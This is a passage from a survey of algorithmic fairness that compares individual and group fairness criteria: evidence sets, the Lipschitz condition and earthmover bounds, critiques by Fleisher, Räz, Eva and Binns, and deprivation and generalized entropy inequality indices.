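Scarcity is a harder case because it does concern other people. Suppose a criterion excuses a university for treating equals unequally when every place is taken. To prove a violation, a rejected applicant would have to show that a place stayed empty, which means counting everyone the university accepted. If the university then accepts more people and fills the empty places, her evidence no longer proves a violation. The criterion therefore lacks the finite evidence property, although her complaint is as personal as any other, since the university accepted her equal and rejected her despite having room.

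Mistakes raise a similar difficulty. A bank that makes 10,000 decisions and treats one pair of equals differently receives the same verdict as a bank that decides every case by whim. Adding people can turn a verdict of "fair" into "unfair" but never the reverse, so large institutions will almost always fail. How the bank treats other people seems relevant to how unfair it is, even if it may not excuse the mistake.

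### Measuring how unfair a rule is

Ben-David and colleagues accept that perfectly fair rules are usually unattainable, and propose several scores for comparing imperfect ones. A person's individual score is 1 if some evidence set in the population identifies that person as mistreated, and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of people whom the rule mistreats. Another score is the probability that k people drawn at random form an evidence set. A third, the edit distance, is the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to make the rule fair.

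The share of people mistreated and the edit distance can differ greatly. In Ben-David and colleagues' example, m people are all similar to each other and the rule accepts only one of them. Each of the others was rejected while a similar person was accepted, so the share mistreated is (m − 1)/m. But rejecting the one accepted person would make the rule fair, so the edit distance is only 1/m. The table uses m = 100 and adds the opposite case, in which the rule accepts everyone but one.

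| Score | 1 of 100 accepted | 99 of 100 accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share mistreated | 99% | 1% |
| Chance that two random people form an evidence set | 2% | 2% |
| Edit distance | 1% | 1% |

Of the scores here, only the share mistreated distinguishes the two rules, because only it depends on who the victims are. Ben-David and colleagues interpret it as the number of potential lawsuits if everyone had access to the relevant comparisons, and the edit distance as the cost of changing decisions. In the first case, an institution that wanted to avoid lawsuits cheaply would level down by taking away the only place.

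They also suggest comparing rules without using a number. One rule is better than another if every evidence set against it is also an evidence set against the other. This criterion is hard to dispute, but it often can't rank two rules. In the chain, the rule that accepts only a2 and the rule that accepts both a2 and b3 are incomparable, because the pair of a2 and b3 is evidence only against the first and the pair of b2 and b3 is evidence only against the second.

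Comparing the average individual score in each group can also show whether mistreatment falls more heavily on some groups, which Ben-David and colleagues call structural injustice. Their Proposition 1 holds that any score used this way must come from a criterion that identifies who was mistreated. The proof uses a single evidence set containing one member from each of two equally common groups. If the score doesn't depend on which of the two is the victim, it has to be the same for both groups by symmetry. If the criterion identifies the victim, the victim's group gets a positive score and the other gets zero.

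The proof shows that a score without named victims can miss an injustice. Such a score can also make the wrong group seem more affected. Suppose both places in the chain go to a1 and a2. The rule then mistreats one member of group A and all three members of group B. Across the 8 evidence sets, members of A appear as mistreated twice and members of B six times. If beneficiaries are counted too, A appears 10 times and B still only 6, so A seems more affected.

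### Objections as evidence

The perception function of Masrour and colleagues rests on the same kind of evidence, although neither paper mentions the connection. Under that function, a rejected person objects if she sees at least one accepted person with the same target outcome. Those two people form an evidence set in which she is the named victim. She would still object if the decisions about anyone else changed or if she had more neighbours.

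The function becomes a criterion if a rule counts as unfair whenever anyone objects. At radius 1, this criterion has k = 2. At a larger radius δ, two people may see each other only through intermediaries. The evidence must then include those intermediaries, so it can require up to δ + 1 people.

When the rule accepts a2 and b3, the chain contains 8 pairs of equal applicants in which one is accepted and the other rejected. The applicants can see 3 of them at radius 1, 5 at radius 2 and all 8 at radius 5. Each of the four rejected applicants is in two pairs, one with a2 and one with b3, so all four have the same complaint by Ben-David and colleagues' standard. At radius 1, b1 differs from the other three only in that it cannot see the evidence for its complaint.

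The connection also holds for groups. A group's fairness visibility is the share of its members who do not object, which is 1 minus the share who can be identified as mistreated from visible evidence. Comparing fairness visibility between groups therefore tests for structural injustice in Ben-David and colleagues' sense, using only the evidence people can see.

The share mistreated therefore has the same weakness as visibility at a large radius. In the earlier example, a university accepts every qualified applicant and, by mistake, one unqualified applicant. If the criterion compares people with the same target outcome, that mistake raises the share mistreated from zero to about 50 per cent in A and 75 per cent in B. A score based on random draws is more robust, because with 1,000 applicants, a rejected one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the person accepted by mistake.

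The link between the two projects depends on one accepted neighbour being enough for an objection. If a person objected only when at least two comparable neighbours were accepted, the evidence would involve three people but would still be final. If she objected only when more than half of them were accepted, no evidence would be final, because more rejected neighbours could always lower the share. The same happens when the function compares scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. An author whose paper scores 0.6 and whose only neighbour scores 0.8 objects, but a new neighbour with 0.3 lowers the neighbours' average to 0.55 and removes the objection. Masrour and colleagues' four axioms permit all of these functions, so they do not imply the finite evidence property.

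### Proving that a rule is fair

Evidence sets can prove that a rule is unfair but not that it is fair. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a record may contain no violations only because the people who would reveal the rule's unfairness have not come along yet.

*The Pokémon Theorem* establishes a limit on proofs of fairness for groups, based on the number of criteria checked instead of the number of people. Each criterion compares an average between two groups, such as the average mark or the acceptance rate. If the groups' data differ at all, then however many of these criteria they satisfy, they violate another.

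For example, suppose a third of group A scores 40, a third 60 and a third 80, while half of group B scores 40 and half 80. Both groups average 60, so a checklist that contains only the average mark shows no difference. But a university that accepts everyone above 70 takes 33 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. The general proof constructs such groups for any finite checklist. A checklist of m criteria, plus the requirement that the shares in group B add up to 1, gives m + 1 equations. If the shares of m + 2 different marks, or other kinds of people, can vary, there is always a way to change them and still satisfy every equation.

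The theorem and the finite evidence property do not conflict. A single violated group criterion shows that the groups differ, just as a single pair can show that a rule violates the Lipschitz condition. But establishing the group violation requires averages over whole populations, and no finite set of members determines those averages if others may join. *The Pokémon Theorem* excludes individual notions of fairness from its framework.

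The theorem's standard is also very demanding, because a checklist certifies fairness only if it guarantees that the two groups have identical data. Whether a remaining difference matters depends on the decision. The theorem also requires data that can take infinitely many values. If 40, 60 and 80 were the only possible marks, two criteria, the average and the share with 80, would be enough. Even with richer data, a few well-chosen criteria may detect nearly all of the difference between the groups. On COMPAS, the difference that remained after applying the best two criteria was too small to measure.

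## What similarity-based individual fairness implies for groups

No finite checklist of group criteria can rule out every difference between two groups, but a condition on pairs of people can limit one difference, the gap in acceptance rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that a rule satisfying their Lipschitz condition departs from demographic parity by at most the earthmover distance between the groups. The name comes from picturing each group as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work means the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. If w(x, x′) is the share of the earth that goes from x to x′, then

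EM(A, B) = the smallest possible Σ w(x, x′) · d(x, x′)

over all plans w that start with group A's distribution and end with group B's.

Suppose each group has three applicants, and two applicants are 0.01 apart for every exam mark between them.

| Groups | Marks in A | Marks in B | Earthmover distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close | 60, 70, 80 | 58, 69, 77 | 0.02 |
| Far apart | 60, 70, 80 | 20, 30, 40 | 0.40 |

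For the close groups, the plan with the smallest average move matches the lowest mark in one group with the lowest in the other, and so on up. The moves are 2, 1 and 3 marks, an average of 2. For the distant groups, every move is 40 marks.

The earthmover distance between two groups is the average distance between matched members when they are matched to make that average as small as possible. By the Lipschitz condition, the chances of acceptance in each matched pair differ by no more than the distance between the two people. The gap between the groups' average chances is at most the average of these differences, so it cannot exceed the earthmover distance.

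If no distance is greater than 1, some rule reaches the limit. A university that gives each applicant a chance equal to their mark divided by 100 satisfies the condition, and the groups' acceptance rates differ by exactly 2 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second. But the theorem describes the worst case, and a lottery with equal chances for all leaves no gap, however far apart the groups are.

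The theorem holds for any two groups, including ones that nobody thought to check. Demographic parity can hold between two groups but fail between their subgroups. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who shows a product to the members of a minority likely to want it, and to the members of the majority least likely to want it. Both groups see the ad at the same overall rate, but interested people in the minority see it more often than interested people in the majority.

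### When the groups are far apart

Dwork and colleagues also describe a case in which their condition gives a minority little protection. Group B is 10 per cent of the population. The metric splits everybody into two clusters, one with high credit scores and one with low. The low cluster contains 90 per cent of B and an equal number of people from A, but because A is nine times as large as B, they are only 10 per cent of A.

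If a lender shows a good loan offer to the high cluster and a worse one to the low cluster, 90 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B see the good offer. The clusters are at distance 1 and people within a cluster are at distance 0, so the earthmover distance between A and B is 0.8 and the condition permits this gap of 80 percentage points. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with a message designed to drive people away. It would lose 90 per cent of B but only 10 per cent of A, while treating similar people identically.

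Adding demographic parity as a second requirement prevents this, but the lender then has to ignore credit scores altogether. Everyone in a cluster must have the same chance of seeing the good offer, and with these proportions the groups' rates are equal only if that chance is also the same in both clusters.

Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise, fair affirmative action, that keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but drops it between them. A lottery matches each member of B to a member of A, keeping the distances between them as small as the other requirements allow, and each member of B receives the treatment of their match. The groups' rates are then equal or nearly equal. On average, the treatment of a member of B breaks the original condition by no more than the distance to their match.

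### Two assumptions about the world

The earthmover distance depends on what the metric measures. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate what a decision-maker would like to know about people, such as ability, from what the data record, such as exam marks. They state two axioms:

- **What you see is what you get.** The distance between two people in the data is within a small ε of the distance between them in what matters.
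- **We're all equal.** The earthmover distance between any two groups, measured in what matters, is below a small ε.

Suppose applicants' marks are 60, 70 and 80 in group A and 50, 60 and 70 in group B. One university divides each applicant's mark by 100 to set their chance of admission, so the average chance is 70 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Another first adds 10 marks for members of group B, which makes the average 70 per cent in both groups.

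If the marks are accurate, the first university treats equally able people alike, while the second gives applicants with 60 marks a 70 per cent chance if they are from B and a 60 per cent chance if they are from A. If instead the exam understates the ability of everyone in B by 10 marks, the groups are equally able and the second university is right. The first then gives different chances to two applicants who both have a true ability of 70. The marks are the same in both cases, so the universities cannot tell from them which case they are in.

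Each axiom supports a different mechanism, or way of turning data into decisions. Under the first axiom, Friedler and colleagues prove that a mechanism that roughly preserves distances in the data is fair to individuals, because the errors from the data and the mechanism add up. If two applicants' abilities differ by 0.05, the data distort that difference by at most 0.01, and the mechanism distorts it by at most another 0.02, then their decisions differ by at most 0.08.

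Under the second axiom, a mechanism that gives all groups similar distributions of decisions provably avoids "group skew". Group skew measures how much distances between groups change from ability to decision, relative to distances within groups. Avoiding it does not protect individuals within a group. Swapping the decisions of a group's best and worst applicants leaves the measure unchanged, because it depends only on the overall distribution.

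Masrour and colleagues' axioms concern how people judge decisions, while these two are claims about the world, and either may be false. Friedler and colleagues also allow the second to be read as a moral commitment that decision-makers should treat groups as equal even if they differ, because the causes of the differences (worse schools, for example) are outside people's control. Data could not refute the second on that reading.

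If both axioms are true, the groups must also be close in the data, within the sum of the two tolerances. Friedler and colleagues read the earthmover theorem as covering this special case, in which treating individuals fairly also produces parity. If the groups are farther apart in the data than that sum, at least one axiom is false, but we cannot tell which from the data. Both are false if the groups differ in ability and the exam exaggerates the difference.

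### Can similar treatment define fairness?

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that the Lipschitz condition cannot define fairness and should be one tool among several. His simplest counterexamples are a system that rejects every college applicant and one that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Both treat similar people similarly, but Fleisher considers both unfair.

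A defender could reply, as Broome would, that these are wrongs of another kind rather than unfairness. Fleisher answers that it would sound odd to correct a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair. He adds that if fairness has this narrower meaning, the definition would matter less to anyone trying to make machine learning ethical. Group criteria also permit universal rejection, so it is no reason to prefer them. The inflated risk scores are a better reason to use several tools, because a calibration check would show that fewer than 70 per cent of the people with a score of 70 per cent reoffend.

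Fleisher's most damaging argument is that the Lipschitz condition cannot define fairness without circularity, because choosing its metric already requires a judgement about what is fair. One university's system learns to favour white applicants, which predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can write down a metric under which it satisfies the condition, and choosing between the metrics requires a prior judgement about when it is fair to take race into account. Fleisher grants that a metric may helpfully collect many such judgements, after which the condition can identify decisions that conflict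 with them.

Researchers have tried to obtain these judgements by asking people how similar two individuals are. Averaging many answers removes random error but, as Fleisher points out, leaves any bias the judges share. If every judge underrates group B's applicants by 10 marks, the average of a thousand judges' marks will also be 10 too low. He suggests checking the result against group criteria, which may reveal bias visible only in the aggregate.

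Fleisher's last argument is that some values have no common measure. Bridget and Claire have equal grades and the same test score of 1300, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. An admissions committee cannot decide between them, and still cannot after Claire retakes the test and scores 1320. Fleisher takes indecision to mean that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student. Bridget's distance from the ideal must then equal Claire's both before and after the retake, but the retake brought Claire closer, so no set of distances can meet all these conditions.

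The argument is weaker than the one about prior judgements, because indecision need not mean that the distances are exactly equal. If the committee is undecided whenever two distances are within 0.03 of each other, the contradiction disappears. The Lipschitz condition also uses the distance between Bridget and Claire, and a committee could agree that they are quite different without ranking them, though it would still be hard to put a number on the difference between charity work and science prizes.

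### Gerrymandering a fair score

Gerrymandering a fairness criterion means manipulating a model so that it still satisfies that criterion but does worse on another. Dwork and colleagues had shown how to gerrymander demographic parity. Räz (2023) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that one can also gerrymander the Lipschitz condition when a model predicts scores, such as an applicant's suitability for a job.

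Any change that moves no two scores further apart preserves the condition. Räz uses two such changes, each applied to a range of scores in which one group is overrepresented. A local contraction gives everyone in the range the same score and lowers the scores above it to close the gap. A folding map reverses the order within the range and lowers the scores above it by twice the range's width.

In this example the range is 0.5 to 0.6, where group A has two members and group B has none.

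| Scores | Group A | Group B | Average of A | Average of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After contraction | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| After folding | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The groups started with equal averages, and folding creates a gap twice as large as contraction does, as in Räz's proofs. Folding is easier to detect because it changes who ranks above whom, so someone with 0.6 would come below someone with 0.5. Contraction never reverses anyone's order, and it can happen innocently, such as when a lender sorts scores into bands.

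The earthmover theorem limits how much damage such a manipulation can do. When the original scores are matched in order, each pair is 0.2 apart, so no change of this kind can make the averages differ by more than 0.2. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, the limit would be zero, which agrees with Räz's finding that the manipulation needs groups with unequal distributions. The manipulation lowered B's average too, so a manipulator who wanted to spare B entirely might not find it worthwhile.

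### Base rates in place of a metric

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, wants to keep the idea behind similar treatment but apply it to groups. A group's base rate r is the share of its members who have the predicted trait, such as defaulting on a loan. Base rate tracking requires that

average h in A − average h in B = r(A) − r(B)

where h is now a risk score. One half of this requirement is that the gap in average scores be no larger than the gap in base rates. Eva observes that this half has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with groups in place of people and base rates in place of the metric.

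The two conditions are similar only in form, because neither implies the other. Suppose the original scores in the table above were everyone's true probabilities, so both groups have a base rate of 0.55. Folding preserves the Lipschitz condition but produces a gap of 0.10 between the groups' average scores, although base rate tracking allows none. Conversely, swapping the scores of one group's safest and riskiest borrowers leaves its average unchanged, so base rate tracking still holds, but similar borrowers may now have very different scores.

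Eva prefers the group version because it uses base rates, which are just proportions, and so needs no metric for individuals. Such a metric could be based on the features a learning algorithm finds predictive of the outcome, but that algorithm might itself be unfair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Equally accurate models can also rely on different features, and so give different results about who is similar.

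That proportion still has to be the right one. If one group's base rate of arrest is higher only because of heavier policing, base rate tracking requires the scores to reproduce the difference. The difficulty has moved from the metric to the target outcome, which we must now assume is a case of what you see is what you get. Eva replies that statistical criteria assess an algorithm's predictions, not how the data arose or how people use the predictions, and that a decision-maker could still give a disadvantaged group preferential treatment. Eva also leaves open whether to compare base rates by differences or by ratios. With base rates of 10 and 20 per cent and average scores of 20 and 30 per cent, the differences match but the ratios do not.

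Eva then considers six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. Four involve treating a group worse, either openly or through a substitute such as place of residence. Base rate tracking can detect these if the groups' base rates are similar. The other two involve choosing the wrong individuals. An employer may favour weak candidates from a minority to build a case against the whole group, or reject one strong candidate from the majority as a token to deflect complaints of bias. Base rate tracking can miss both because the groups' averages need not change.

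Eva answers that the Lipschitz condition can detect these cases only with a metric that nobody has, and that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect them if there were many. The second answer does not cover a single token rejection, which hardly affects a group's error rate, or an employer who swaps good and bad candidates equally often in both groups, since the error rates then rise together. In both situations, one pair of people would be enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition.

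Eva mentions a stronger version of that condition, under which differences in treatment must equal the distances between people. It would exclude universal rejection and Räz's contractions. But it still does not determine who should get a better score, because adding a constant to every score preserves the size of every difference, and so does reversing the scores so that the worst candidate gets the best score.

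### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns argues that apparent conflicts between the two kinds of fairness are really disagreements about why groups differ. If the differences come from people's own choices, one can compare individuals by their raw scores or require a model to be equally well calibrated in each group. If they come from unjust circumstances, one can adjust the similarity metric or require demographic parity. For instance, a college that thinks adversity lowers one group's test scores by 100 points can treat applicants from that group with 1500 as similar to others with 1600. On this view, a man who objects to losing an interview to a woman with slightly weaker qualifications assumes that raw qualifications are a fair comparison, which the employer denies.

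The earthmover theorem shows how far this reconciliation goes. In the example with marks of 60, 70 and 80 in one group and 50, 60 and 70 in the other, adding 10 marks to the second group makes the distance zero. Every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the adjusted metric then also satisfies demographic parity. But if the university thinks that injustice explains only half of the difference, it will add 5 marks, and the condition will permit a gap of up to 5 percentage points. To remove that gap, the university must either overrule its own view of who is similar or use only rules that happen to produce no gap. Binns presents the two explanations as ends of a spectrum, and his argument works best when one of them accounts for the whole difference.

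In *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, Kamishima formally connects individual and group fairness by comparing only people whose non-sensitive features are identical. For demographic parity, the result is the same as leaving the sensitive feature out of the model. The similarity metric of Dwork and colleagues can use the sensitive feature, for example to adjust the scores of disadvantaged students, but Kamishima considers the two definitions compatible on the grounds that this metric ignores it.

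Kamishima's individual parity is the Lipschitz condition with a crude metric, in which two people are at distance 0 if their features are identical and at distance 1 otherwise. The earthmover distance is then the share of one group without an identical counterpart in the other. With the marks above, two thirds of each group have a counterpart, so the limit on the gap is 33 percentage points instead of 10. A university reaches this limit by accepting only the applicant with 80. With more detailed features, there may be no counterparts, and so no limit. Kamishima recognises that requiring identical features is too strict when they are continuous, and suggests comparing people in a small neighbourhood instead.

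Räz proves that in the extreme case, where the features identify everyone uniquely, this metric permits any rule. He takes this as a counterexample to Binns's claim that individual fairness is incompatible with individual justice, which means judging each person on their own circumstances. But the metric also permits an institution to decide without looking at anyone's circumstances, so it allows individual justice but does not require it.

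The most recent review is less optimistic than Binns about combining the two kinds of fairness. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe them as often mathematically incompatible, and cite a result that, under common conditions, a model can satisfy both only in trivial cases. They illustrate the problem with cut-offs. In the same example, a cut-off of 65 for everyone accepts two thirds of one group and one third of the other. Lowering it to 55 for the second group equalises the rates, but the university then accepts one applicant with 60 marks and rejects another. (Strictly, the single cut-off violates the Lipschitz condition too, since it separates 60 from 70.)

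The phrase "under common conditions" matters because the requirements do not always conflict. In the lender's two clusters, giving everyone the same chance was the only way to satisfy both. But suppose half of one group has a mark of 40 and half has 80, while everyone in the other group has 60. Setting each applicant's chance of acceptance at their mark divided by 100 satisfies the Lipschitz condition and accepts 60 per cent of each group, while rewarding higher marks. Whether the requirements conflict therefore depends on the groups, the metric and the rules the decision-maker will consider.

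Benítez-Peña and colleagues nevertheless agree with Fleisher and Räz that neither individual nor group fairness is sufficient and that developers should consider both. They survey methods that do this and examine the trade-offs each involves. They find that developers still use individual fairness less than group fairness, largely because it is hard to specify who is similar to whom.

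## Axiom systems that single out one formula

The four axioms of Masrour and colleagues allow a person with 33 neighbours to judge in 630 different ways, even if only the number of accepted neighbours matters. Economists who study deprivation and inequality have axiom systems that allow only one formula, or one family of formulas with one or two parameters. These full characterisations rest on assumptions that the network axioms do not require.

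### Deprivation as a sum of gaps

The sociologist W. G. Runciman wrote in 1966 that a person is relatively deprived of something if he lacks it, sees others who have it, wants it and thinks it feasible that he should have it. In 1979 the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki applied this idea to income. In the form that Bossert and D'Ambrosio (2005) use in *Dynamic Measures of Individual Deprivation*, the deprivation of person i in a society of n people is

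S(i) = (1/n) · Σ (z(j) − z(i)), summing over everyone j who has more than i

where z is income. Suppose four colleagues earn 10, 20, 30 and 50 thousand pounds. The one on 20 earns 10 less than one colleague and 30 less than another, so her deprivation is 40/4 = 10.

Ebert and Moyes published the first axiomatic characterisation of this index in 2000. Bossert and D'Ambrosio (2004), in *Reference Groups and Individual Deprivation*, gave another, with five axioms. In the example, their axioms lead to the formula like this:

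1. Additive decomposability lets us consider the richer colleagues separately. Her deprivation is what it would be if only the colleague on 30 earned more than her, plus what it would be if only the colleague on 50 did.
2. Under focus, the incomes of people who are no richer than her don't matter. We can therefore raise the lowest income from 10 to 20.
3. Under translation invariance, subtracting the same amount from every income changes nothing. Subtracting 20 leaves one colleague with 10 (or 30) and everyone else with 0.
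4. Under linear homogeneity, multiplying every income by some number multiplies deprivation by the same number. Her deprivation is therefore 10 (or 30) times what it would be if one colleague had 1 and everyone else had 0.
5. Normalization sets deprivation in that simple case at 1/n, which is 1/4 here. The total is 10/4 + 30/4 = 10.

The same steps work for any incomes, so no other index satisfies all five axioms. None of the axioms is redundant, because for each one, some index violates it but satisfies the other four.

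| Axiom violated | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Additive decomposability | The largest gap, divided by n |
| Focus | Yitzhaki's index, divided by one plus the number of poorer people |
| Translation invariance | The sum of the richer people's incomes, divided by n |
| Linear homogeneity | The sum of the square roots of the gaps, divided by n |
| Normalization | Twice Yitzhaki's index |

The economist S. Paul objected in 1991 that Yitzhaki's index does not change when money moves between two people who are both richer than i. For example, if the two richer colleagues both earned 40, the deprivation of the colleague earning 20 would still be 10. Paul thought people envy a raise more when it goes to somebody slightly richer than when it goes to somebody much richer. The index with square roots fits his view, so he could keep four of the axioms and reject linear homogeneity.

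Ebert and Moyes require an index to work for every possible reference group, whereas Bossert and D'Ambrosio take the reference group to be the whole society. An axiom that compares the same person in two reference groups makes no sense when there is only one, so Bossert and D'Ambrosio had to replace some of Ebert and Moyes's axioms. Ebert and Moyes's approach is closer to a social network, where everyone has their own neighbourhood, but one can also apply Bossert and D'Ambrosio's approach by treating each neighbourhood as a small society.

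### The index for yes-or-no decisions

If the outcome is a decision instead of an income, accepted people have no deprivation, because nobody can do better than them. A rejected person falls short of every accepted person by exactly 1, so her deprivation is

S = k/n

where k is the number of accepted people in her reference group and n is the size of the group, including her.

In the chain of six applicants, all four rejected applicants have a deprivation of 2/6 if they compare themselves with everyone. If they compare themselves only with their neighbours, it is 1/2 for a1, 1/3 for a3 and b2, and 0 for b1. The applicants with a positive index are exactly those who object under the network perception function. In general, that function is the index with a cut-off at zero, once the reference group contains only the person and their comparable neighbours:

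f(v, h) = 1 if S(v) = 0, and 0 otherwise

Restricting the group this way partly restores Runciman's feasibility condition, which Yitzhaki's formula leaves out. An unqualified applicant may not think it feasible to get what a qualified friend got.

The equivalence holds for yes-or-no decisions, since nobody does worse than a rejected person, but not for scores. Suppose a paper scores 0.6 and its two comparable neighbours score 0.3 and 0.8. The neighbours' average is 0.55, so the author is content under the network function. But the author's deprivation is 0.2/3, or about 0.07, because under the focus axiom the worse paper cannot compensate for the better one. Unlike the network function, the index with a cut-off at zero keeps the finite evidence property when decisions are scores, because one better-off neighbour is enough for an objection and adding neighbours cannot remove it.

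If a rule accepts a share p of the population and people compare themselves with everyone, average deprivation is p(1 − p). It is zero when the rule accepts everyone or no one, and highest when it accepts half. Runciman predicted this pattern for promotions at work.

### Being overtaken

Bossert and D'Ambrosio also extended the index to two periods, because people may feel worse about someone who has just overtaken them than about someone who was always ahead. Their extended index is

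D(i) = αʳ · S(i), with α ≥ 1

where r is the number of people who are richer than i now but were not before. Suppose an employee and her three colleagues all earned 30 last year, and two of the colleagues now earn 40. Her deprivation in Yitzhaki's sense is 20/4 = 5. If α is 1.5, being overtaken twice raises it to 1.5² × 5 = 11.25.

Two of the additional axioms produce the factor αʳ. Under separability, the past affects deprivation only through r, and a higher r never reduces deprivation. Under proportionality, each additional person who overtakes i multiplies deprivation by the same factor. The axioms do not determine α, so they characterise a family of formulas.

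The axioms exclude any α below 1, which would describe the driver in Hirschman's tunnel, who at first feels better when the other lane starts to move. The exclusion comes entirely from the part of separability that requires that a higher r never reduce deprivation. Whether the exclusion is right depends on what people infer from others' progress.

### Inequality indices for algorithms

Yitzhaki's index applies to one person. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use economists' indices for whole populations to decide which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. They first assign each person a benefit

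b = h − y + 1

which is 0 for someone wrongly rejected, 1 for someone who gets the decision they deserve, and 2 for someone wrongly accepted. They then measure how unequal the benefits are. They recommend inequality indices because of the axioms behind them:

- Anonymity: it does not matter who has which benefit.
- Population invariance: duplicating the whole population changes nothing.
- The transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one reduces inequality, provided that the recipient doesn't end up ahead.
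- Subgroup decomposability: total inequality is a weighted sum of the inequality within each group, plus the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average.

The economist Anthony Shorrocks proved that, together with scale invariance and some technical conditions, these axioms leave only the generalized entropy indices and their positive multiples. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, give the formula as

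I(α) = Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

where μ is the average benefit, and logarithms replace the powers when α is 0 or 1.

Speicher and colleagues' main example has ten people in three groups of two, four and four, and five of the ten deserve acceptance. The table compares two algorithms, with α = 2.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly rejected (b = 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Correctly treated (b = 1) | 6 | 4 |
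| Wrongly accepted (b = 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Average benefit in each group | 1, 1.25, 0.75 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Unfairness within groups | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| Unfairness between groups | 0.025 | 0 |
| Total unfairness | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both algorithms have μ = 1. The squared benefits add up to 14 for Algorithm 1, so its total is (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2. They add up to 16 for Algorithm 2, so its total is (16 − 10)/20 = 0.3.

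Algorithm 1 is fairer than Algorithm 2 under every index in the family, whatever the value of α. Moving one unit of benefit from somebody Algorithm 2 wrongly accepted to somebody it wrongly rejected gives the same distribution of benefits as Algorithm 1, so the result follows from anonymity and the transfer principle.

Algorithm 2 has no unfairness between groups, even though it treats six of the ten people wrongly. It accepts as many people from each group as are qualified, but most of the people it accepts are unqualified. A group's average benefit is its acceptance rate minus its share of qualified people, plus 1, so equal averages amount to Eva's base rate tracking. A developer who minimised only the between-group part of total unfairness would choose the algorithm that is worse overall.

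Speicher and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments with existing methods for training fair models. The methods removed unfairness between groups, but that could be a small fraction of the total unfairness. The methods could also increase unfairness within groups, sometimes so much that the model became more unfair overall than one trained in the ordinary way.

### What the entropy axioms leave open

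α did not matter in that example, but it often does. Suppose one algorithm wrongly accepts three people out of ten and another wrongly rejects one, and neither makes any other mistakes. With α = 1, the wrongful rejection is worse, at 0.105 against 0.058. With α = 2, the three wrongful acceptances are slightly worse, at 0.062 against 0.056. The axioms therefore do not determine how many undeserved acceptances are as bad as one undeserved rejection.

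The axioms also do not determine the benefits. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that other values are possible, and Jin and colleagues allow any benefits of the form a(h − y) + c, as long as c exceeds a by at least 1. This choice can reverse a ranking too. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, Algorithm 1 scores 0.2 and rejecting all ten people scores 0.5. With benefits of 2, 3 and 4, the scores are 0.022 and 0.020. The differences between the benefits are the same in both cases, but the index depends on their ratios, and therefore on what counts as zero benefit. It is not obvious why a wrongful rejection should count as zero, since the person may have other options.

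An advantage of the approach is that an auditor needs no similarity metric, only the decisions and a reliable record of what people deserved.

### Absolute and relative inequality

Yitzhaki's index depends on differences between people, while generalized entropy depends on ratios. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) say in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* that there is no consensus on whether to measure fairness in absolute or relative terms. They compare eight common measures of absolute inequality and show that only two pairs are equivalent when there are more than three people.

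The choice affects whether a measure rewards levelling down. The table shows this for six equally qualified applicants, for whom b is the decision. It includes the Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of relative inequality, which equals average deprivation divided by average income (here, the acceptance rate).

| Accepted | Average deprivation | Gini coefficient | Generalized entropy, α = 2 |
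| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

Taking places away from the last few accepted applicants reduces average deprivation but increases relative inequality. The relative measures are undefined under complete levelling down, when nobody gets in, because they require dividing by zero.

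In *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, Wei (2026) characterises the Gini coefficient using axioms for ranking Lorenz curves. A Lorenz curve shows what share of total income the poorest 10 per cent of people have, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under this curve. Wei proves that ranking distributions by this area is the only ranking that satisfies six axioms. One is the moral premise that a distribution is at least as good as another if its curve is nowhere lower. Most of the others require consistency. For instance, if one curve ranks above another, averaging each with the same third curve must not change their order.

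A further axiom requires the same consistency when one averages the curves horizontally instead of vertically. Without it, the other five axioms would also allow formulas that give more weight to the part of the curve that describes the poorest people, so someone who cares most about the poorest has a reason to reject this axiom. The result shows how much follows from a weak egalitarian premise combined with the consistency conditions. Wei accepts that it does not derive equality from morally neutral premises.

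### A partition axiom and its correction

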